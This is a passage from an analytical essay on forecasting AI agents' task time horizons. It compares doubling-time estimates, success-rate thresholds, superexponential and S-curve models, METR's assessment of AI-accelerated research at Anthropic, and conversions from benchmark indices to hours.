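The main argument for using all the data since 2019 is that noise matters less over a longer period. If the true doubling time is 131 days and METR's estimate of the latest model's horizon is twice what it should be, comparing that model with one from three years earlier gives 9.4 doublings instead of 8.4, and an estimated doubling time of 117 days. Comparing it with a model from one year earlier gives 3.8 doublings instead of 2.8, and an estimate of 96 days. A regression spreads the error over more points, but the error still affects estimates from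 short periods more.

The old data have a weakness too, because METR could measure GPT-2 and its immediate successors only on very short, single-step tasks, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR says that tasks under a minute test knowledge that software engineers need but don't require agency. A trend line from 2019 therefore starts with tasks close to quiz questions and ends with software projects. METR found that without those short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. That was a good answer to the problem in March 2025, but it is less reassuring now that the fits to later data disagree by a factor of two.

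The argument for a recent window is that companies changed how they improve their models. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, which Lee calls its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Companies also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, which include most of METR's. If these changes have driven progress since 2024, then the pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4 no longer applies, and averaging it in makes the forecast too slow.

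The trend may have changed again since. METR's staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

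That comparison period is already the fast stretch of METR's chart. If a speed-up of 1.9 times carried over to time horizons, an 89-day doubling time would become 47 days, and time horizons would have reached a work-month in August 2026, six months after Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time reported for public models on TH2 is 110 days, more than twice as long. The unreleased models may account for part of the gap, and an index of benchmark scores needn't rise at the same rate as a time horizon. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speed-up comes from the choice of comparison period.

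The same problem affects METR's own chart. On TH1.1, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, so the chart is flat for most of that year. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days. A line from the November version gives 116 days because it leaves out the flat stretch. Starting the window in 2024 shortens the doubling time in the same way.

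The end of the window affects the doubling time just as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025, with TH1 horizons of 173 and 289 minutes. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, the doubling time for 2025 is 165 days if the window ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 115 if it ends with Opus 4.5. Greenblatt's 135 days for 2025 and Redwood Research's three and a half months differ partly because only one was calculated after that autumn's models came out.

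If forecasters try several time windows and keep the one with the steepest or neatest line, the trend will partly reflect that choice. They can avoid this by choosing the rule for selecting models before looking at the data, such as "all record-setting models from the last three years", and keeping to it even if the next model falls below the trend. Alternatively, they can publish the dates from several windows side by side.

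One point in favour of the 2024 break is that METR wrote in March 2025, before the later models came out, that growth might have accelerated in 2024. Those models were therefore a fair test of the idea, and even the slower of the two estimates for 2025, a doubling time of 165 days, is faster than the long-run 196 days.

A doubling time of 110 to 130 days seems the best choice for a straight-line forecast at the end of 2026. This range includes METR's fit since 2023 and the figure reported for TH2. The 89-day figure depends on a favourable starting point, and 196 days would require progress to become slower than it has been since 2023.

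### Asking for a higher success rate

All the dates so far are for a 50% chance of success. An employer who wants 80% has to wait until the 80% horizon reaches the same length. If both horizons double at the same pace, the extra wait is

D × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

so the date depends on the ratio between the two.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model that fixes this ratio: the exponential curve, with its constant risk of a fatal mistake. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, then an eight-hour task is like two of those in a row, and its chance is 25%. The chance of success on a task of length t is

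p = (1/2)^(t ÷ H)

where H is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with H as the half-life. Setting p to 0.8 and solving gives t = H × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × H. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13.

The same calculation works for any success rate. The last column below uses METR's logistic curve instead, with the slope implied by GPT-5's published horizons.

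| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon (Ord) | Extra doublings (Ord) | Extra doublings (GPT-5's logistic curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

At 131 days per doubling, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast date by seven months on Ord's model and nearly eleven on the logistic curve. Raising it from 50% to 99% delays the date by more than two years on Ord's model and almost three on the logistic curve. The figures in the bottom row of the table are purely extrapolated.

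Measured ratios of 50% to 80% horizons are mostly larger than the 3.1 that Ord's model predicts. In its first paper, METR found 50% horizons roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. Aaron Staley, a LessWrong commenter, puts the usual ratio at five to six and argues that three is the lowest plausible value, because a ratio of three would require an agent's successes on the parts of a task to be independent.

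A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to raise the ratio. For example, an agent could follow Ord's model exactly but have a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% at 40 minutes, mostly because of failures on the hard half, and to 50% at three hours. The ratio would be 4.5, even though every task follows the model. Real task suites also mix easy and hard tasks, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and always failed others.

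Claude Opus 4.5 has the most extreme gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's TH1 figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 10.7. Taken at face value, the 80% horizon lagged the 50% horizon by 3.4 doublings, or 15 months at 131 days per doubling.

A very high ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon probably shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model has become less reliable on short tasks, because it can also come from surprisingly good results on long ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers short tasks. The invented agent from the earlier example succeeded once in six attempts at the 16-hour task and never at the 64-hour one. If it had succeeded 3 times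 at 16 hours and twice at 64, with everything else unchanged, its 50% horizon would rise from 4 hours to 13. Its 80% horizon would fall from 89 minutes to 84, even though the agent did no worse at any length.

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is at least 5.2, close to the traditional value. Going from 3.1 hours to 40 hours takes 3.69 doublings.

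| Doubling time | Wait for a 40-hour 80% horizon | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 328 days | March 2027 |
| 110 days | 406 days | May 2027 |
| 131 days | 483 days | August 2027 |
| 196 days | 723 days | March 2028 |

These dates are at least 7 to 15 months later than the same model's 50% horizon would give for a work-week. They also assume that the 80% horizon grows as steadily as the 50% horizon. METR's first paper supported this assumption, but it has not always held for later models. On TH1, the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. The 80% horizon then grew about sevenfold in less than five months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, although part of that increase may come from the change of suite.

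If the 50% horizon stays about five times as long as the 80% horizon, an agent with an 80% chance of completing work-week projects will have a 50% horizon of about 200 hours, which is longer than a work-month. A forecast that agents will complete four out of five week-long projects by a certain date would then imply that they will also complete about half of the projects that take a person a month.

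## Deciding whether the trend will bend

A straight-line forecast assumes that every doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last. Some forecasters expect doublings to come faster, because an agent that can handle long tasks may need few new skills for longer ones, or because AI agents may speed up the research that produces better agents. Others expect doublings to slow as computing power or training material runs short.

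### Why doublings might get shorter

People finish projects that last a year or a decade, so a system that could do any intellectual work a skilled person can do would have no maximum task length. Its horizon would in effect be infinite, but a horizon that doubles at a steady pace is finite on every future date. If such a system ever arrives, horizons must therefore go through a period of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's first time-horizon paper, considers this a good argument.

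This argument doesn't show when the trend would bend. The bend could start at a horizon of 50 hours or of 50 years, and only a bend at 50 hours would matter for multi-day projects. People also fail at long projects, so a system that merely matched skilled people would have a long but finite 50% horizon, at the project length where half of them fail.

Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the bend might come early, because the planning and error-correction skills that get an agent through a long task carry over to longer ones. Ord's model, in which an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake, shows how strong this effect could be, since halving that risk doubles the agent's horizon. If an agent catches 90% of its serious mistakes before they do any harm, raising that to 95% would halve the number that get through and double its horizon. The next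 doubling would need only 2.5 more percentage points, and the one after that 1.25. If the agent improved by one point a month, these doublings would take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 months, and after ten months it would catch every serious mistake.

Real agents probably won't improve that neatly. The last mistakes they stop making are likely to be the hardest to notice, such as misunderstanding what the customer wanted. If each percentage point of improvement takes longer than the one before, the trend could stay straight.

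The other argument for shorter doublings is that AI companies use their own models to do research. A better model speeds up the work on its successor, which then speeds up the work on the next one. Whether this shortens the doublings depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes a company's research 20% faster, but the next doubling takes 8% more work. The next doubling would then take 1.08/1.20, or 90%, of the time the last one took. If it took 20% more work, the two effects would cancel out and the trend line would stay straight. If it took 30% more, the next doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, even though AI had made research faster.

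### What a bend does to the date

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

D × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

months. With q = 0.9, for example, each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of four months.

| Each later doubling | Work-week (1.7 doublings) | Work-month (3.8) | Work-year (7.4) | Six work-years (10) |
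|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 7.2 months | 17.5 months | 41 months | 64 months |
| Same length | 7.0 months | 15.2 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10% shorter | 6.7 months | 13.2 months | 22 months | 26 months |
| 20% shorter | 6.4 months | 11.4 months | 16 months | 18 months |

The four curves give dates for work-week projects that fall within about three weeks of each other. The dates are six months apart for work-month projects and almost four years apart for projects of six work-years. A forecaster who only cares about multi-day projects can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over the curve's shape, because the choice of doubling time matters much more. For year-long projects, the shape largely determines the forecast.

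Taken literally, the curves in the bottom two rows reach an infinite horizon on a particular date, because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. That period is 40 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 20 months if each is 20% shorter.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecasts that the trend will bend come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years.

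The project's current timelines model is a feedback loop that starts from "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute gives a longer time horizon, which lets AI take over more of a company's coding. Faster coding speeds up research, which makes the algorithms more efficient and raises effective compute again. The first big milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire programming staff. The forecaster has to choose how long a time horizon such a system would need.

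A parameter called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor is the ratio of the progress needed for one doubling of the horizon to the progress needed for the previous one. At 1, every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute. Below 1, doublings get easier and the horizon grows superexponentially, as in the argument about fully general systems. Above 1, they get harder. The feedback from AI research is a separate part of the model, so it can speed up progress even when the factor is 1.

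Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. One of the model's authors replied that the range is even wider, because the model also allows doublings to get harder, which can make the date arbitrarily late. With the factor at 1 and that author's other settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2035. The author put little weight on that date because it depends on other subjective choices, including the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

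The table's last column shows the same sensitivity. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of years, the forecast has to cover ten or more doublings, and small changes in the length of each one add up. To try to avoid this problem, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model, as METR notes in its report on the winter of 2025–26. The simplified version directly tracks how much AI speeds up research, without using time horizons.

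### titotal's critique

The original *AI 2027* timelines model had a simpler superexponential option, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025, the physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this option in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing among other things that such a curve reaches infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts.

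In the table, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. At that pace, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches six work-years in 26 months, and an agent with a 12-second horizon, which is 3,600 times shorter, reaches it in 36. If every doubling took four months, the shorter horizon would add almost four years instead of 10 months. A forecast made this way therefore depends very little on measurements of what current AI can do.

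titotal also objected that the curve didn't fit the past. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, earlier doublings must have been longer. Running the example backwards from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 puts a two-second horizon in 2014, but GPT-2 reached it in 2019. To pass through both points, each doubling would have to be about 4.5% shorter than the last. That curve reaches the work-month in 14 months, only a month sooner than the straight line, and six work-years in 33 months instead of 40.

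Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, accepted some of titotal's technical criticisms and revised it. He stood by superexponential growth because the case for it rested on the argument about fully general systems, not on a fit to past data. That is a fair reply on whether the horizon trend will bend at some point, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure or a bend that starts now, and those two choices produced the early dates.

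A curve that fits the past may still be the wrong description of it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared straight lines with hyperbolic curves, which get ever steeper towards a fixed date, by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. That seems more like a single change of pace than a steady bend, but a few years of record-setting models are too little data to be sure. If the pace changed only once, in 2024, the best forecast is a straight line through the recent data, but if the pace is continuously increasing, even that line will be too slow.

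### Compute and the one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Computing power is the most obvious thing that could run short. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker note that training compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year between 2019 and 2025. They argue that algorithms improve largely because companies use compute to run experiments. If so, progress from both training compute and better algorithms depends on compute, and the horizon's growth rate should be proportional to compute's.

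On that assumption, if compute growth falls from 3.5 times a year to 2 times, each doubling of the time horizon takes 1.8 times as long. METR's reported doubling time of 110 days would become 199 days, and the horizon would take 13 months to grow from a work-week to a work-month, instead of seven and a half. When Whitfill and his co-authors applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute, a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate arrived seven years later than in a straight-line extrapolation of the trend.

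Such a long delay depends on the model's assumption that AI can't speed up algorithmic research enough to keep progress going without more compute, and the other side mainly argues that it can. Strict proportionality also fits later events poorly, because horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before, apparently without any matching jump in the growth of compute. Proportionality may still hold over a decade, but it hasn't predicted growth in individual years well.

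The recent speed-up may be temporary. When companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, it used only a small part of their training compute. If it uses 1% of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. If it uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can therefore grow only about as fast as compute in general, and horizons might return to their old seven-month doubling time.

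Even if growth later returned to its old pace, the jump would leave a permanent lead. Two years of doubling every three and a half months gives nearly seven doublings instead of about three and a half, so horizons would end up roughly ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace.

Long tasks are also harder to train on. Someone has to write them, along with the programs that check the results. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a one-hour task in 12 minutes but needs eight hours for a 40-hour one, so the same number of agents makes one attempt in the time it used to make 40. A pass or fail at the end also gives little indication of which of several hundred decisions was the mistake. Training on short tasks may be enough if planning and error correction carry over to long ones as Todd describes, so this is partly the same disagreement as before.

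### S-shaped curves

Many technologies grow exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally level off. The usual formula is the logistic curve, this time with the horizon itself plotted against the date. The horizon's proportional growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 2% of the ceiling, the rate is 2% lower than at the start, and at 50% it is half the starting rate.

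An S-curve looks almost exponential until it nears its ceiling, which makes it nearly impossible to detect early but also makes a distant ceiling unimportant. Suppose horizons can never exceed a work-year. Starting from 12 hours with an initial doubling time of four months, they reach a work-month in 15.7 months, two weeks later than under exponential growth. If the ceiling is 200 hours, just above a work-month, they take 25 months. So anyone who uses an S-curve to argue against a multi-day forecast needs a reason to think the ceiling is close to the target.

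In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the steepest point had already passed. They presented this as a demonstration of how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as their own forecast. The demonstration works, since both curves fit the same data, but the S-curve has matched later results poorly. A logistic curve drawn in hours is steepest at half its ceiling, so if horizons had already passed that point when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the ceiling would be no more than 24 hours. There have since been reports of models finishing work-week tasks in METR's longer suite.

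### Pauses

Companies could also slow down on purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

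If all the leading companies pause for three months and then resume at the old pace, the trend reaches every target three months later, whether the target is a work-week or a work-year. A lasting agreement to go at half speed would instead lengthen the doubling time, doubling the wait for every target. If companies only delay releases, the horizons of internal models keep growing while those of public models stall, then jump when releases resume.

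### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed look from inside a leading company at whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents.

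The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and its 95% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

Much depends on the three unreleased models. Their training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Zvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. But adding them raised the estimate only from about 1.7 (the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model) to 1.9.

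The estimate also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast across METR's alternative analyses, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around twice as fast. The figure is 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, so that part of the rise was catching up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

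Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. In round numbers, suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the last year. If 5 of those 19 points came from the larger run, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace.

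Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it, and Ord's objection to the published part still stands. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

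### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Its best guess is that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR thinks other causes played a large part at first, in late 2025. Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The speed-up also began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits the view that AI is the main cause.

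Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor. Suppose AI makes half of the research work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The research then takes 54% of the old time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate.

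Anthropic's redactions make the 80% figure very hard to judge. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic cut it, according to Zvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

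Anthropic's account has moved towards METR's. The company had set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed it.

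### Rising inputs or a feedback loop

One explanation economists give for steady technological progress is that people keep putting more into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The steady pace of Moore's law therefore depended on a huge increase in research effort. On this view, METR's trend is straight because compute, staff and spending have all grown exponentially, and it will bend when that growth slows.

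METR's team started from much the same view. They thought a large acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Rodriguez says he now thinks he was seriously wrong.

The finding doesn't refute the economists, though. AI labour is also an input to research, and at Anthropic it has grown enormously. In a feedback loop, unlike an ordinary increase in inputs, progress itself produces more of the input. But the loop leads to runaway growth only if each improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one. A speed-up of 1.9 times shows that AI is helping a great deal, but a single measured change can't show whether the next year will bring another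 speed-up.

If it did, according to Rodriguez, two years' worth of progress would take one year, and the same amount would then take six months, three months and six weeks. This is the earlier formula with each step half as long as the last, and it reaches infinity after 24 months. Research speed would have to double with every two years' worth of progress, on top of any increase needed to offset harder problems. METR looked for limits in algorithms, compute and data, and found nothing likely to block further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public version.

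Public time horizons don't yet show a second acceleration, since the 110-day doubling time reported for TH2 is longer than METR's earlier estimate of 89 days. An acceleration may appear once the internal models are released.

A sudden change of pace affects a work-month forecast far more than a gradual one. Suppose the best models reached the work-week in September 2026, and the next doubling takes 110 days. If the doubling time stays constant, they reach the work-month in April 2027. If each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, they get there less than four weeks sooner. If all of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up carried over to public horizons at once, they would get there around the end of December 2026. If the gains from reinforcement learning ran out and the doubling time went back to seven months, they would get there in November 2027.

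## Estimating the horizon from other measures

A forecast that starts from today's best model needs that model's time horizon, but often no usable measurement exists. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. For some of the strongest models it did test, such as Claude Mythos Preview, it could give little more than a lower bound. In such cases, forecasters estimate the horizon from the model's scores on other tests.

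### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most of these estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, or a variant of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score follows the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

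where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a benchmark with an α of 1, and 95% on a benchmark with an α of 3.

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model both have scores on a hard benchmark. The middling model then links the other two. The calculation doesn't use release dates.

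The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The original GPT-4 gets 126. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The highest score on 1 September 2026 was 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Two models with the same index can have quite different horizons on software tasks, because a single number leaves out each model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software fixes, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

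### From index points to hours

To convert capability into a time horizon, Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured and fitted a line to about 60% of them, chosen at random, keeping the rest to test it. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes, while METR's figure on TH1 was 138. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives 37 minutes instead of 56. These errors are about a third in each direction.

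Single benchmarks mostly did worse. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons less well than guessing the average every time. This is odd for a test made of software tasks, but so few models had both a benchmark score and a measured horizon that one or two unusual results can ruin the fit. Unusual results can also make a fit look too good, which may have happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that reached an R² of 0.97 on only about ten models.

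Forecasters often use a simpler conversion, in which five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI says this was roughly true when the index launched, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule for the 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, with data to the end of 2025, was about 15. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days.

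The five-point rule is approximate. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives about 4.5 points per doubling on the published scale. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores give a fitted slope of 3.8 points per doubling of the 50% horizon across the eight models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 that have TH1.1 horizons.

| Index points per doubling | Doubling time at 14 points a year | Doubling time at 15 points a year |
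|---|---|---|
| 5 (rule of thumb) | 130 days | 122 days |
| 4.5 (Ho and colleagues' formula) | 117 days | 110 days |
| 3.8 (eight TH1.1 results) | 99 days | 92 days |

These figures all fall between the 89 and 131 days that METR measured on TH1.1, and the 110 days reported for TH2 is near the middle. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it is circular. If the index rises by 15 points in a year while horizons double three times, a forecaster will calculate five points per doubling. Dividing the 15 points by five then gives back the three doublings that METR measured. The index adds new information only for models that weren't used to calculate the conversion.

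The conversion rate also appears to have changed. Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If each doubling of the horizon had always taken the same number of index points, both would have sped up by the same factor at the same time. On these figures, a doubling took about 36% more points after the two changes than before them.

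The index is also a poor guide to small differences between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but METR's TH1.1 horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 50% longer than for GPT-5.

### Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours

Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's late-2026 estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but doesn't give the success rate. This is probably a 50% horizon, because Naam puts index-based estimates of the 80% horizon at 33 times the 16 minutes he derives from OpenAI's internal data, or about 9 hours.

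Todd used Anthropic's version of the index. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Todd had called the separate version a complication in an earlier post.

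Todd's estimate assumes that Anthropic's internal tests measure the same abilities as METR's tasks, and that each index point continues to lengthen the horizon by the same percentage. TH1.1 had no tasks over 30 hours with which to check the second assumption. METR's November update offers a partial check. According to press reports, the best models finished tasks of about 40 hours on TH2, which is close to the top of Todd's range, but the reports don't make clear whether they describe the same models at the same success rate.

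Earlier estimates for Claude Mythos Preview show how far such predictions can differ. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, April 2026) fitted a line to 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who blogs as abstatisticalconsulting, used Anthropic's index and predicted 40.3 hours, with an R² above 0.99. Both lines fit past data closely, but their predictions are 1.3 doublings apart, or nearly five months at 110 days per doubling.

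The second prediction soon changed as well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which changed all the scores slightly. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same consultant redid the calculation and got 33.8 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a sixth lower than before, although the model itself had not changed.

METR couldn't measure the 50% horizon precisely enough to test the prediction. It estimated the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the consultant's predictions of 5.5 hours originally and 4.6 hours after the revision. But METR had tested an early version of the model from February or March, while Anthropic's index score was for the version it launched on 7 April. The consultant argues that the launch version may have been better. That is plausible, because the UK AI Security Institute found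 a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The difference in versions also means that nobody has properly tested the prediction.

### Beyond the longest measured tasks

Forecasters most need to convert index scores to horizons for models too capable for METR's suite to measure well, but the conversion is also least reliable for those models. The line through the eight TH1.1 results gives Claude Fable 5 a horizon of 43 hours. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that model's index score is 159.3 to 165.8, twice as wide as the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the line were exactly right, that interval would correspond to horizons from 24 to 77 hours.

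The strongest models' scores are less certain because these models have solved most of the older benchmarks, and few models have done well on the newer ones. When almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, it is hard to tell whether the benchmark is very difficult or extremely difficult. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI notes that companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. The index would then overstate those models' ability.

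Small differences in the conversion rate also matter more as the forecast moves further from current scores. Epoch AI's trend reaches an index of 170 on 1 January 2027, which the eight-model line converts to 164 hours, almost exactly a work-month. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and assuming the horizon doubles every five points gives 96 hours. At Claude Opus 4.6's score, the two methods differ by less than 10%.

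A high R² is little evidence that the line is accurate, because it measures how closely the line fits METR's published horizons, including any errors they share. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often shifts the horizons by a factor of two in either direction. If the 10-hour tasks in TH1.1 happen to be unusually easy for AI, all the strong models' horizons will be too long, and the line will be too high even though it fits them closely.

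Fithian and Nguyen warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time could also change on longer tasks, and that checks on a straight-line model would not detect such a change. Their own method would detect it, but it needs long tasks with known human times.

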